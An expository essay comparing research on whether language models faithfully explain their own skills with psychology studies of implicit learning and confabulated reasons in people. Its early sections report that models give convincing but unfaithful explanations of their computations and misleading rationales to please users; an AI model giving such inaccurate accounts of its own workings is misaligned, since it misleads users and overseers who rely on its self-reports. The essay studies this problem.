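# Can a language model explain skills it learned without being told the rules?

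## How a model learns to do a thing and how it learns to talk about it

Claude, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 by running two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude is asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, the method children learn at school.

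An answer like that is a self-explanation, which is a model's statement, in ordinary language, of how or why it does what it does. A self-explanation is faithful if it matches what it describes, and this one does not match the model's computation. Anthropic's guess is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without that help. If that is right, the model learned the skill and the explanation from different examples, and the two agree only if something makes them agree. The concern applies well beyond arithmetic, because models acquire most of their skills by implicit learning, which means learning from examples without being told the rule.

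### Where the abilities come from

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It calculates those probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pre-training, developers give the model a vast body of text, mostly written by people, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers don't program in rules for grammar or addition. Weights that produce correct sums are better at predicting text that contains sums, so training favors them, however they compute the answers.

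Post-training comes next, and gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report. In one form, the model writes several answers to the same request, and training shifts its weights toward the answers people would find most helpful. In another, the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as code or mathematical proofs, and training shifts its weights toward the reasoning that led to correct answers.

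Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers can let it change every weight, or they can train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Training an adapter takes less computing power than changing every weight, and experimenters also like adapters because they can use them to install a skill whose rule they know exactly. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model picks up the task from them.

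None of these procedures checks an explanation against the process it is supposed to explain. The essay *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* goes through them stage by stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text that other people wrote. When a forum post contains the words "I carried the 1", the "I" is the person who posted, and the model does well by predicting the sentence, whatever its own weights did with the numbers. A good model of people helps with that task far more than a good model of itself. When training is based on people's preferences, the model does well by knowing what users like. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, add that rewarding helpful-sounding answers can encourage convincing confabulation, meaning reasons that sound sincere, whether or not they are, but did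 not produce the behavior. Training on checkable answers looks more promising, since a model that could monitor its own reasoning might solve more problems. But the model can also spot a bad argument by rereading what it has written, as it would with someone else's text.

This argument justifies a default expectation, but training produces many things that nobody asked for. The essay allows that models might become good at imitating people by becoming like them inside, including in their ability to observe themselves, though it calls the idea very speculative. Only measurement can show whether accurate self-description ever develops without anyone training for it, and measuring it requires deciding what the description should be accurate about.

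### Three things an explanation can match

A convenient example comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, who trained adapters to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters. In one of their prompts the model picks a hotel for Prometheus. It sees two hotels, each with a distance from the city center, a room size, a guest rating, a noise level and a building age. Behind each character stand five preference weights between −100 and 100, which the researchers generated at random (these are facts about the character's taste, and have nothing to do with the weights of the network). A hotel's score is

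U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

A hotel's score is the sum of its five attributes, each rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, then multiplied by its preference weight pᵢ. The hotel with the higher score wins. The training examples show which hotel won but not the preference weights.

Suppose Prometheus has a weight of −100 for noise, +50 for guest rating and zero for everything else. Hotel A is quieter than hotel B by a quarter of the noise range, which gives A 25 points. Hotel B's guest rating is higher by three tenths of the rating range, which gives B 15 points. Hotel A therefore scores 10 points more than hotel B.

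An explanation can match the model's behavior, meaning what it does on new inputs. Anyone can check the claim "For Prometheus I would take hotel A" by giving the model that choice. They can check a general rule by using it to predict choices the model has not yet made. A match is always relative to some range of cases. If Prometheus prefers quiet hotels, and these are mostly far from the center, then "Prometheus likes to be out of town" will predict most of the choices but fail when he is offered a quiet hotel downtown.

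An explanation can match the decision criteria, meaning which factors matter and how much. "Noise counts against a hotel, and twice as heavily as reviews count in its favor" correctly describes Prometheus's criteria. The out-of-town rule gets them wrong, even where it predicts his choices well. To check such claims, Atkinson and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method, to find the preference weights that best reproduce a set of choices. They then compared these with the weights the model reported.

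An explanation can also match the mechanism, which Barez and colleagues use to mean the organization of a model's internal activity that produces a particular behavior. "I scored each hotel and compared the totals" is a claim about mechanism, and it can be false even if the model names the right criteria. The network could instead calculate how the hotels differ in noise and in ratings, then weight and add those differences without ever computing a total for either hotel. The two procedures are algebraically equivalent and always pick the same hotel, so finding out which one the network uses requires looking inside it, not observing more choices.

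The experiment also offers evidence on whether a model can learn to describe its own preferences accurately without being trained to. Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to report its preference weights in separate conversations from those in which it made choices, and never trained it on such reports. In their main run, on an open model with 32 billion parameters, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely after 1,000 training steps (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely tracked its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well, but their reports never caught up. At two sizes, the reports were somewhat negatively correlated with the choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

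In that study, "faithfulness" means that an explanation matches the model's decision criteria. Other researchers define the word differently, which explains some of their disagreement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help a second model predict the first model's behavior, and concluded that they carry information about the first model's decision criteria. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), defines faithfulness as accuracy about the underlying decision process, which is closer to mechanism. It calls self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", where plausible means convincing to a human reader.

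They give three reasons for the doubt. First, models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, since an explanation is more output from the same process. Second, asking for an explanation may change the decision, as shifts in accuracy suggest. Third, models produce coherent but misleading rationales, for instance because they tend to try to please the user or because they make things up.

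The claim about access is too strong. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, copies internal results from earlier words forward to later ones, so traces of how it reached an answer could in principle reach the explanation. Whether they do is an empirical question. The worry about altering the decision is sound. Atkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the choice from the report, but as a result their model reports only a standing tendency, not what happened in a particular decision. Misleading rationales certainly occur, which shows that self-explanations can fail, but not how often or on which subjects. Herrewijnen and colleagues also think the usual tests of faithfulness suit language models badly, so "questionably" seems the right adverb for their position. They do not claim to have shown that the explanations are false.

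### Five routes to a true report

Suppose a model correctly reports that noise matters most in its choices for Prometheus. How far to trust its next report depends partly on how this one came to be true, and in particular on whether the model had privileged access. Privileged access is an advantage in describing a system that comes from being that system, and that an outside observer with the same information lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger: you know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words.

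Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that whether an observer can recover preference weights like these depends on what the observer sees. Someone who sees a single prompt can't recover them, but someone who can collect many of the model's choices can do so by running the regression. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard for introspection. They require the model's way of reaching the answer to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same resources.

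The most ordinary way for a model to report its behavior correctly is to read its own earlier output. A model that has already chosen twenty hotels in the same conversation can notice that it keeps choosing the quiet one. Anyone else who reads the conversation can notice this too, so it is not privileged access. The standard dispute here concerns temperature, a setting that controls how readily the software around a model picks unlikely words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a model judge its own temperature from text it had just written. They were willing to call this introspection because a causal chain runs from the setting, through the text, to the report. Song and colleagues object that the text is open to everyone, so the report can depend on the setting without involving privileged access. When a model writes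 out its reasoning before it answers, direct knowledge of an internal state and inference from its own output become difficult to separate, as the essay *Introspection in LLMs* observes.

A model can also describe itself by applying a general theory of how people or AI systems behave. Most travelers dislike noise, so "I prefer the quiet hotel" is a decent guess about almost anyone. Morris and Plunkett (2025) give a human example in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Someone reads in a popular psychology book that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind, and correctly concludes that they do it too, without ever having noticed themselves doing it. This takes no privileged access, because anyone who read the book could conclude the same about them. A model's claim that it carries the 1 looks like the same kind of guess, but an incorrect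 one. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but their smallest model gave reports somewhat better than chance before any fine-tuning, and they suspect that common sense influenced both the choices and the reports. Random preference weights are meant to rule this out, because no general theory predicts that Prometheus will strongly prefer old buildings.

Self-simulation means silently running the task and reporting the result. A model asked for the second letter of the country it would name next in a list can choose the country internally and then report the letter. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, because an observer cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But a single simulation reveals only which hotel the model would pick, not why. To find its criteria, the model would have to simulate many choices and look for the pattern, much as the regression does.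 Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states and use a different term for self-simulation.

People usually use "introspection" to mean a report that draws on the internal state that produced the behavior. In this case, the same representation of Prometheus's dislike of noise would tip the choice toward hotel A and supply the −100 in the report. The model would then have privileged access, at least compared with an observer who cannot read the network or sample its choices at length. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this kind of introspection by scoring how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then comparing the two profiles. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for models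 that did not. The two groups' scores overlap, so the measure cannot establish whether a single model introspects. The researchers allow that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports correctly on itself through a process unconnected to the one behind its choices.

Even if the same internal state produced both a model's behavior and its report of that behavior, some would not call the report introspection. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* imagines a model with one stored description, "the assistant likes risks", which it consults both when it gambles and when someone asks about its character. The essay denies that this involves looking inward. Singh and colleagues likewise require a state that represents another state, not just one that leads to a true sentence. Both objections concern what counts as introspection, and a shared state would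 still be a strong reason to believe the report.

That dependence is missing when the same training instills a behavior and, separately, a matching self-description. Thousands of examples in which Prometheus takes the quiet hotel might change the weights that produce the model's choices and, separately, the weights that produce sentences about Prometheus. The sentences would then describe the choices correctly without either depending on the other. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. It can easily pass for privileged access in a test, since the model beats an outsider who sees only the prompt. But a second model that had learned the same description and never chosen a hotel would report just as well, so the advantage does not come from being the system described. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by altering the internal state behind the choices. A report that draws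 on that state should change too, while a separately instilled description would stay the same and become false. This is difficult to test because fine-tuning changes many things in a network at once, and using it to alter the preference may also change the description.

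## Experiments on people who learn a rule they cannot state

Most people can hear that a sentence in their native language is wrong without being able to say which rule it breaks. How they learned to do this is hard to study because volunteers already know their language. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by inventing a miniature language of letter strings and having people memorize samples of it. He coined the term "implicit learning" for how they learned its rules. His experiment became the standard test of whether people can learn a rule they can't state, and psychologists still disagree about what it showed.

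### Reber's artificial grammar

The rules of such a language form a finite-state grammar, which works like a map of one-way paths, each marked with a letter. Anyone who follows the paths from the start to a permitted stopping point, writing down the letters along the way, produces a legal string. Here is a simplified version of a grammar that both Reber's group and their critics have used:

- Start: write M and go to point 1, or write V and go to point 2.
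- Point 1: write T and stay at point 1, or write V and go to point 3.
- Point 2: write X and go to point 1.
- Point 3: stop, or write T and stop, or write R and go to point 2.

To spell MTTVT, you go from the start to point 1 (M), around the loop twice (TT), on to point 3 (V) and out (T). VXTV and MVRXV are also legal. MXVT is illegal because no path marked X leaves point 1.

Reber had one group of people memorize strings from a grammar like this and another group memorize random strings of letters. He did not mention any rules. The more legal strings people had studied, the more easily they memorized new ones, so they were evidently learning something about the structure. Reber then told them that the strings had followed a complex set of rules, but not what the rules were, and asked them to sort 44 new strings into legal and illegal.

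People got 79 percent of the strings right, according to *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994), a critical review of the field. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997), a more sympathetic review, gives 69 percent for the same experiment. Both figures are well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and later studies typically find about 65 percent. Yet people could not state the rules when Reber asked for them. He concluded that they had worked out the grammar unconsciously and were applying it.

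Other researchers found the same gap in tasks that didn't involve letters. In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent had volunteers manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the volunteer chose how many workers to employ, and the computer showed how much sugar they made. The volunteers tried to reach a set output and hold it. This was hard because output also depended on the previous turn's output, so the same number of workers could produce different amounts.

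Volunteers got better at running the factory with practice but had little to say about how they did it. Dienes and Berry report that many protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote only that they raised or lowered the workforce to change the sugar level. Practice did not improve their answers to written questions about what the factory would do next. Explaining the principles to people improved their answers but not how well they ran the factory.

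Nissen and Bullemer's 1987 task measured how quickly volunteers responded. A light appeared at one of four places on a screen, and the volunteer pressed the key below it. For some volunteers, the lights followed a repeating sequence of ten positions. These people quickly got faster, then slowed down substantially when the experimenters switched to a random order, so they had learned something about the sequence.

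A follow-up study asked people whether they had noticed a pattern. Those who had noticed nothing, or could give no more than three positions of the sequence correctly, had still become nearly a tenth of a second faster, compared with about two tenths for people who could recite the whole sequence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because knowing three positions could be enough to produce a substantial speedup, as Dienes and Berry point out.

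### Measuring what learners can say

People who can't state a whole rule may still be able to say something useful about it. In 1989 Robert Mathews and colleagues measured how much by having learners instruct other people. The learners briefly studied some legal strings, then classified several hundred more, with feedback after each. After every ten strings, they gave complete instructions for the task. The researchers gave transcripts of these instructions to a second group, who had not studied any strings and had to classify them by following the instructions.

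According to Dienes and Berry, the second group did substantially better than chance, and its scores rose over the session in the same way as the learners'. But it always did worse than the learners. The instructions contained real knowledge of the task, but less than the learners were using.

It is difficult to say how much less. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, note that people make mistakes in following instructions, which makes the instructions look worse than they are. In one study of control tasks like the sugar factory, people who received a nearly perfect rule still reached only 60 percent. Instructions can also look better than they are if they quote sample strings, because the recipients can learn from the samples, just as the learner did.

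Stanley and colleagues, who ran the study with the nearly perfect rule, also had learners write instructions for others. Learners sometimes improved suddenly, but the instructions they wrote at that point were no more useful than their earlier ones. Only instructions written about four blocks of trials later helped other people perform better. Perhaps the learners first acquired the skill and then worked out a description by watching themselves use it, or they may have known the rule earlier and needed time to find the words. We can't tell which from the delay alone.

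Dienes and colleagues applied the stated rules themselves instead of relying on human recipients. Their main group saw 20 legal strings six times each, for five seconds at a time, and then classified 50 test strings twice, getting 65 percent right. The researchers asked them to describe every strategy they had used and every rule they suspected, even if they weren't confident about it. They then applied each person's rules mechanically to the test strings, counting a string as half right if no rule covered it. The rules scored 55 percent. People's own scores were almost uncorrelated with the scores of their stated rules (a correlation of 0.03).

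The experimenter then asked the same people narrower questions, showing them the beginning of a string, such as MT, and asking whether each of the five letters could come next and how sure they were, from 1 to 5. The researchers used these answers to calculate a prediction for each test string. They went through the string letter by letter, added the person's confidence if they had accepted the letter, subtracted it if they had rejected it, and took the average.

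Suppose someone accepts M at the start with a confidence of 5, accepts T after M with a confidence of 4, and rejects V after MT with a confidence of 1. MTV then scores (5 + 4 − 1)/3, or about 2.7. If this is higher than the person's average over all the strings, the method predicts that they will call MTV legal. The predicted judgments were correct under the grammar 63 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 65 percent for people's actual judgments.

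So people could reveal nearly everything they were using if they were asked about it in small pieces. But it is debatable whether answering such questions counts as reporting what one knows. Someone might accept T after M because it feels right, and be no more able to say why than when judging a whole string. Dienes and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and doubt that a definition can settle which tests measure explicit knowledge.

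### Letter pairs instead of rules

Asking people for the rules of the grammar makes sense only if they learned those rules. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed that people mostly remember which letters they have seen next to each other. In the small grammar above, no legal string contains the pair MX, so anyone who knows this can reject MXVT without knowing about the points and paths.

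In one experiment, some students studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes, and others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings, with common pairs appearing more often. The list didn't show how pairs combine, so nobody could have learned the grammar from it. It also didn't show which letters can begin a string, so the researchers excluded test strings with an illegal first letter. On the remaining test strings, students who had seen whole strings got 59 percent right, and those who had seen only pairs got 61 percent.

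This shows that knowing the pairs is enough to do the task about as well as people do, but it doesn't show that people who study whole strings rely on pairs. In another experiment, students studied whole strings and then rated individual pairs on a six-point scale, from certain they had never seen the pair to certain they had. Perruchet and Pacteau calculated how well each student would have done by rejecting every string that contained a pair the student didn't recognize. The score was the percentage of illegal strings correctly rejected minus the percentage of legal strings wrongly rejected, so guessing gives zero. The simulated students scored 18.9, and students who had classified the strings themselves scored 17.2. Conscious recognition of pairs was therefore enough to account for the students' performance.

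A string like VRXV is a harder test. Its pairs, VR, RX and XV, all occur in the legal string MVRXV, but VRXV is illegal because only X can follow an opening V. Perruchet and Pacteau found that students who had studied whole strings scored about 20 points on strings with an illegal pair and only 7 on strings with a legal pair in the wrong place. Students who had studied scrambled strings scored about zero on both. So people learn a little about where pairs belong, and most of that seems to concern the opening pair, though the researchers consider the finding about the opening pair only suggestive.

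Knowledge of letter pairs cannot explain why people who have studied strings in one set of letters can classify strings that follow the same grammar in a different set, or even in music. In studies that Dienes and Berry describe, people could transfer what they knew to new material if they had trained on whole strings, but not if they had trained only on pairs. The effect is small, however. In one experiment with tones and lights, people scored 58 percent in the medium they had trained on and 54 percent in the other. People probably succeed at the standard task mostly by knowing letter pairs, with a little help from more abstract knowledge of the strings' pattern.

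If that is right, many of the people who "could not state the rule" may have been describing themselves correctly. A student who says "I rejected it because MX looked wrong" has not stated the grammar, so her answer counts as a failure when marked against it. But her answer may still be a faithful report of the criterion she used.

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey had already found evidence for this in 1984. They asked people to mark the part of each string that made it legal or illegal, and the marks predicted, without significant error, how well people classified the strings. But a mark does not fully specify the person's reason for making it. In Perruchet and Pacteau's example, someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, that it can't come fourth, or that R and T don't belong together.

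Shanks and St. John turned this kind of criticism into two requirements for anyone who claims that people have learned something without being aware of it. Under their information criterion, the researcher must show that the awareness test measures the information that improved performance. Under their sensitivity criterion, the awareness test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. To meet the second criterion, they suggest making the awareness test as similar as possible to the performance test, with the same cues and different instructions. The cues matter because memory research shows that people regularly recognize items they failed to list from memory.

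They use a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues to show what can go wrong. A digit appeared in one quarter of a screen, and volunteers pressed a key to indicate which quarter. On every seventh trial the digit was hidden among 35 others, and its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined where it appeared. Over 4,608 of these trials people got faster, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. Nobody could state a rule. But to count as aware, a volunteer had to give all four earlier positions and the one that followed. The digit's position on the sixth trial alone made two of the four quarters twice as likely as the other two. Someone who had noticed only that would have become faster and still counted as unaware.

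The sugar factory experiment has a similar problem. Later experiments suggest that people mostly learn what to do in particular situations, as if building a table of situations and responses, rather than how the factory works. According to Dienes and Berry, they can say how many workers to employ in a situation they have already handled successfully, but do no better than chance in unfamiliar ones. This would explain why practice did not help people answer questions about the factory's general behavior, which they had not needed to learn.

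A 1992 study by Lovibond met Shanks and St. John's demanding criteria. Volunteers saw pictures of flowers and mushrooms, and a mild electric shock followed one of the pictures. Throughout, they moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock, so the test measured their awareness of exactly what there was to learn, as they were learning it. Only people who consciously expected the shock after the right picture showed a stronger skin response to that picture. Shanks and St. John also reviewed research on subliminal learning, conditioning, artificial grammars and reaction-time tasks, and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning in any of these areas.

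### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Dienes and Berry concede much of this. They see no convincing evidence, at least for letter strings, that people have knowledge a good direct test would miss. They reply that people can pass such a test and still be unaware of knowing anything, like a quiz contestant who keeps answering correctly but sincerely believes they are guessing. They argue that this lack of awareness is closer to the ordinary meaning of "unconscious", and they describe two ways to test for it.

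The guessing criterion uses only the answers that people call guesses. Suppose Anna classifies 100 strings and says she was guessing on 40 of them. If she is right, she should get about 20 of the 40 correct. If she gets 26, she seems to have knowledge she is unaware of. Guessing alone would produce a score at least that high about one time in 25, so researchers look at groups rather than one person. Dienes et al. (1995), in *Unconscious knowledge of artificial grammars is applied strategically*, found that people were substantially above chance even when they believed they were guessing. By this measure, about a third of all responses rested on purely implicit knowledge.

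The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose Ben gets 65 of 100 strings right and says he is confident about 50 of them. If he can tell when he knows the answer, he might get 40 of the confident ones right and 25 of the other 50. If he gets 33 and 32, his confidence doesn't predict which answers are correct, and by this criterion he lacks awareness of what he knows.

In a 1992 study by Chan, some people memorized strings and others looked for rules. Both groups classified strings equally well, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for the memorizers and 0.54 for the rule-seekers. Because the memorizers' correlation was still above zero, Dienes and Berry suggest treating the measure as a matter of degree.

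People who say they are guessing may have a faint hunch that they are cautious about reporting, in which case the guessing criterion is another insensitive test of awareness. Dienes and Berry's review contains some evidence against this. When people had to generate random numbers aloud while classifying, they did worse on answers they had some confidence in, but no worse on answers they called guesses. This suggests that guesses draw on a different kind of knowledge, although answers closer to chance also have less room to get worse.

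Both criteria concern whether someone knows that a string is legal, and a person can know that without knowing why. English speakers are justifiably certain that "a big red ball" sounds better than "a red big ball", so both criteria would class their knowledge as conscious, but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Dienes and Scott, in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, therefore distinguish judgment knowledge, which is knowing that a particular string is legal, from structural knowledge, which is knowing the features that make it legal. They describe intuition as conscious judgment knowledge combined with unconscious structural knowledge.

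To measure both, they trained 25 volunteers on one of two grammars and tested everyone twice on the same 58 strings. Half of the strings followed one grammar and half the other, so the strings that were legal for volunteers trained on one grammar were illegal for those trained on the other, and nobody could succeed by choosing strings that just looked orderly. After each answer, the volunteer ticked a box to say whether it was based on a guess, an intuition, a rule they could state if asked, a memory of the training strings, or something they had known beforehand. "Guess" meant that they could just as well have flipped a coin, and "intuition" meant that they had some confidence but no idea why the answer was right.

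Volunteers classified 64 percent of the strings correctly and attributed 81 percent of their answers to guessing or intuition. Both kinds of answer were more accurate than chance. The fifteen people who gave enough answers of each type to compare were right 65 percent of the time when guessing or using intuition and 76 percent of the time when citing a rule or a memory. People also got the same string wrong both times more often when they cited a rule or a memory. One would expect this if they were consciously applying a mistaken rule, but the comparison included only ten people.

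Dienes and Scott found that people gave many correct answers they said they could not explain. The results provide less support for the reasons people did claim to have. Volunteers who ticked "rules" did not have to write the rule down, so the higher accuracy of those answers does not show that the rule was correct or that it produced the answer.

### The dispute since 2020

Recent criticism has focused on measurement quality. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, warn against drawing strong conclusions from a lack of correlation when the measures are unreliable. Dienes and Shanks, who had been on opposite sides of the argument for decades, are both co-authors.

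Their point follows from a standard formula. A test's reliability is the degree to which it gives the same people the same scores again, on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise in two tests shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose that awareness and performance have a true correlation of 0.5, but each test has a reliability of only 0.3. The observed correlation will then be about 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 25 people. A researcher might conclude that performance does not depend on awareness when the tests were too noisy to show that it does.

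Noise also causes problems when researchers select people who seem unaware. Some people who score at chance on an awareness test are aware but had bad luck. If they then perform well on the main task, their success looks like unconscious knowledge. This is regression to the mean, in which people with unusually low scores on one measurement tend to score closer to their true level on a second.

Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in data from 12 studies of unconscious processing, covering 35 effects, and found the reliability of the awareness measures "concerningly low". Low reliability makes the error possible, but it doesn't show that any particular effect is false. Both criteria that Dienes and Berry recommend are vulnerable to noise. The zero-correlation criterion depends on finding no correlation, and the guessing criterion selects the answers people label as guesses,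 a label they may not apply consistently.

In *The power of the cognitive unconscious*, Ziori (2023) still argues that people can learn without conscious awareness. Experimenters now tend to combine several measures of awareness. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, which deals with how a syllable's tone changes next to other tones, used verbal reports but noted that they can miss knowledge people are unsure of or have forgotten by the time they are asked. It describes the guessing criterion and the zero-correlation criterion as further ways to assess awareness.

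In a 2026 experiment on rhythm, *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations*, people said whether their answers came from guessing, intuition, memory or rules, much as Dienes and Scott's participants had. They attributed 24 percent of their answers to guessing, 37 percent to intuition and only 8 percent to rules. The guesses were more accurate than chance and about as accurate as the answers attributed to rules.

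The intuitions were no better than chance, which is odd because people were supposed to have some confidence in these answers. In Dienes and Scott's experiment, intuitions had beaten chance. People may be worse at sensing when they know a rhythm than when they know a string of letters. The result could also be an accident, since the experiment had 25 people and their answers were spread over four categories. The guesses still count in favor of unconscious knowledge, but this result is a reason not to put much trust in the boundary between the categories.

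It therefore remains unsettled whether any of this knowledge is unconscious. The original observation, that people can do more than they can freely put into words, has held up much better. Shanks and St. John accept that there are "numerous satisfactory demonstrations" of it and say that it matters for applied psychology. They compare it to the difference between recalling something unaided and recognizing it when it is in front of you. On their view, someone who can't explain how she classifies strings may have all the relevant knowledge available to consciousness and still be unable to retrieve it when asked a question as broad as "What were the rules?"

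## Invented reasons in people and in models

Reber's volunteers could not explain everything they had learned to do, but people also confidently give reasons that had little to do with what they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that this is common. They thought that even correct explanations come from general assumptions about why people do things, which happen to be right in that case.

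### Stockings and detergent

In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

Nisbett and Wilson aren't sure why position had this effect. They suggest that shoppers habitually looked at everything before choosing. They also admit that some people may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly.

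Embarrassment is a less likely explanation for another of their results. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. Memorizing related pairs raised the frequency of the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

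Some of those reasons may have been true. If 20 students in 100 say Tide and 10 would have said it anyway, the word pair made no difference to half of those 20. It may only have nudged the rest toward a brand they already knew. But the students were also poor at recognizing the influence when the researchers asked about it directly. For each answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent. For some answers, no students noticed a real effect, and for others, many more reported an influence than could have experienced one.

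### Outsiders who gave the same reasons

These errors show that explanations can be wrong, but not where the explanations come from. Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, studied that question. They had women read a long file about someone applying to be a crisis counselor. Versions of the file differed in whether they mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how these five factors had affected each rating.

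Since only some readers saw each detail, the researchers could calculate its actual effect. Suppose readers who learned about the coffee spill rated the applicant's likability 5.2 on average, and the others rated it 4.8. The spill then raised her rating by 0.4, whatever the readers said about it.

A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect their liking for her. The table shows the correlations of the readers' reports with the observers' guesses and with the actual effects.

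| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Readers correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, where most people would expect academic credentials to count. The observers were equally accurate (0.98). For the other ratings, the readers' reports had little relation to the actual effects, but the observers' guesses were still similar to those reports.

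Observers who had never opened the file did just as well as the readers, so the readers didn't need inside knowledge to reach 0.94 for intelligence. That figure is therefore not good evidence that people can observe their own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation.

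The shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common source than the shared successes. Two students who both get an exam question right may each have worked it out, but if they make the same odd mistakes, they probably used the same source. Here, that source was probably common sense about what makes people like each other.

The study is still a fairly small basis for such a large claim. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so it can't show whether the readers most influenced by the coffee also reported the most influence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objected that using the resemblance to observers as evidence confounds the test, and that participants may have responded to cues about what the researchers expected.

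### Defending a choice they did not make

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. This effect, called choice blindness, is easier to interpret than the stockings result, because a feature found only in the rejected face can't be why someone chose the other one. People notice more when the subject matters to them. In a later study of moral and political attitudes, they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

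The most dramatic cases come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow, so it could not have known why his left hand chose the shovel. This shows that someone can give a fluent reason without any access to the real one, though it doesn't show how often people with intact brains do so.

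### Which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report what they were paying attention to. Their reports are most reliable if they think aloud while they work, or answer a specific question immediately afterward, while the information is still in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something people never paid attention to, they have nothing to remember and must infer an answer.

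Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked him how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he correctly said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he came up with a description that didn't match the patterns.

Reports made during a task can be very accurate. In a 1963 study, Dulany and O'Connell had people state the rule they were using as they sorted cards. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

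Nisbett and Wilson accept much of this, agreeing that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and the intermediate results of their thinking. So on either view, a person who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 should be able to say so. Ericsson and Simon found that people describe a process less fully once it has become automatic, so well-practiced skills are harder to report.

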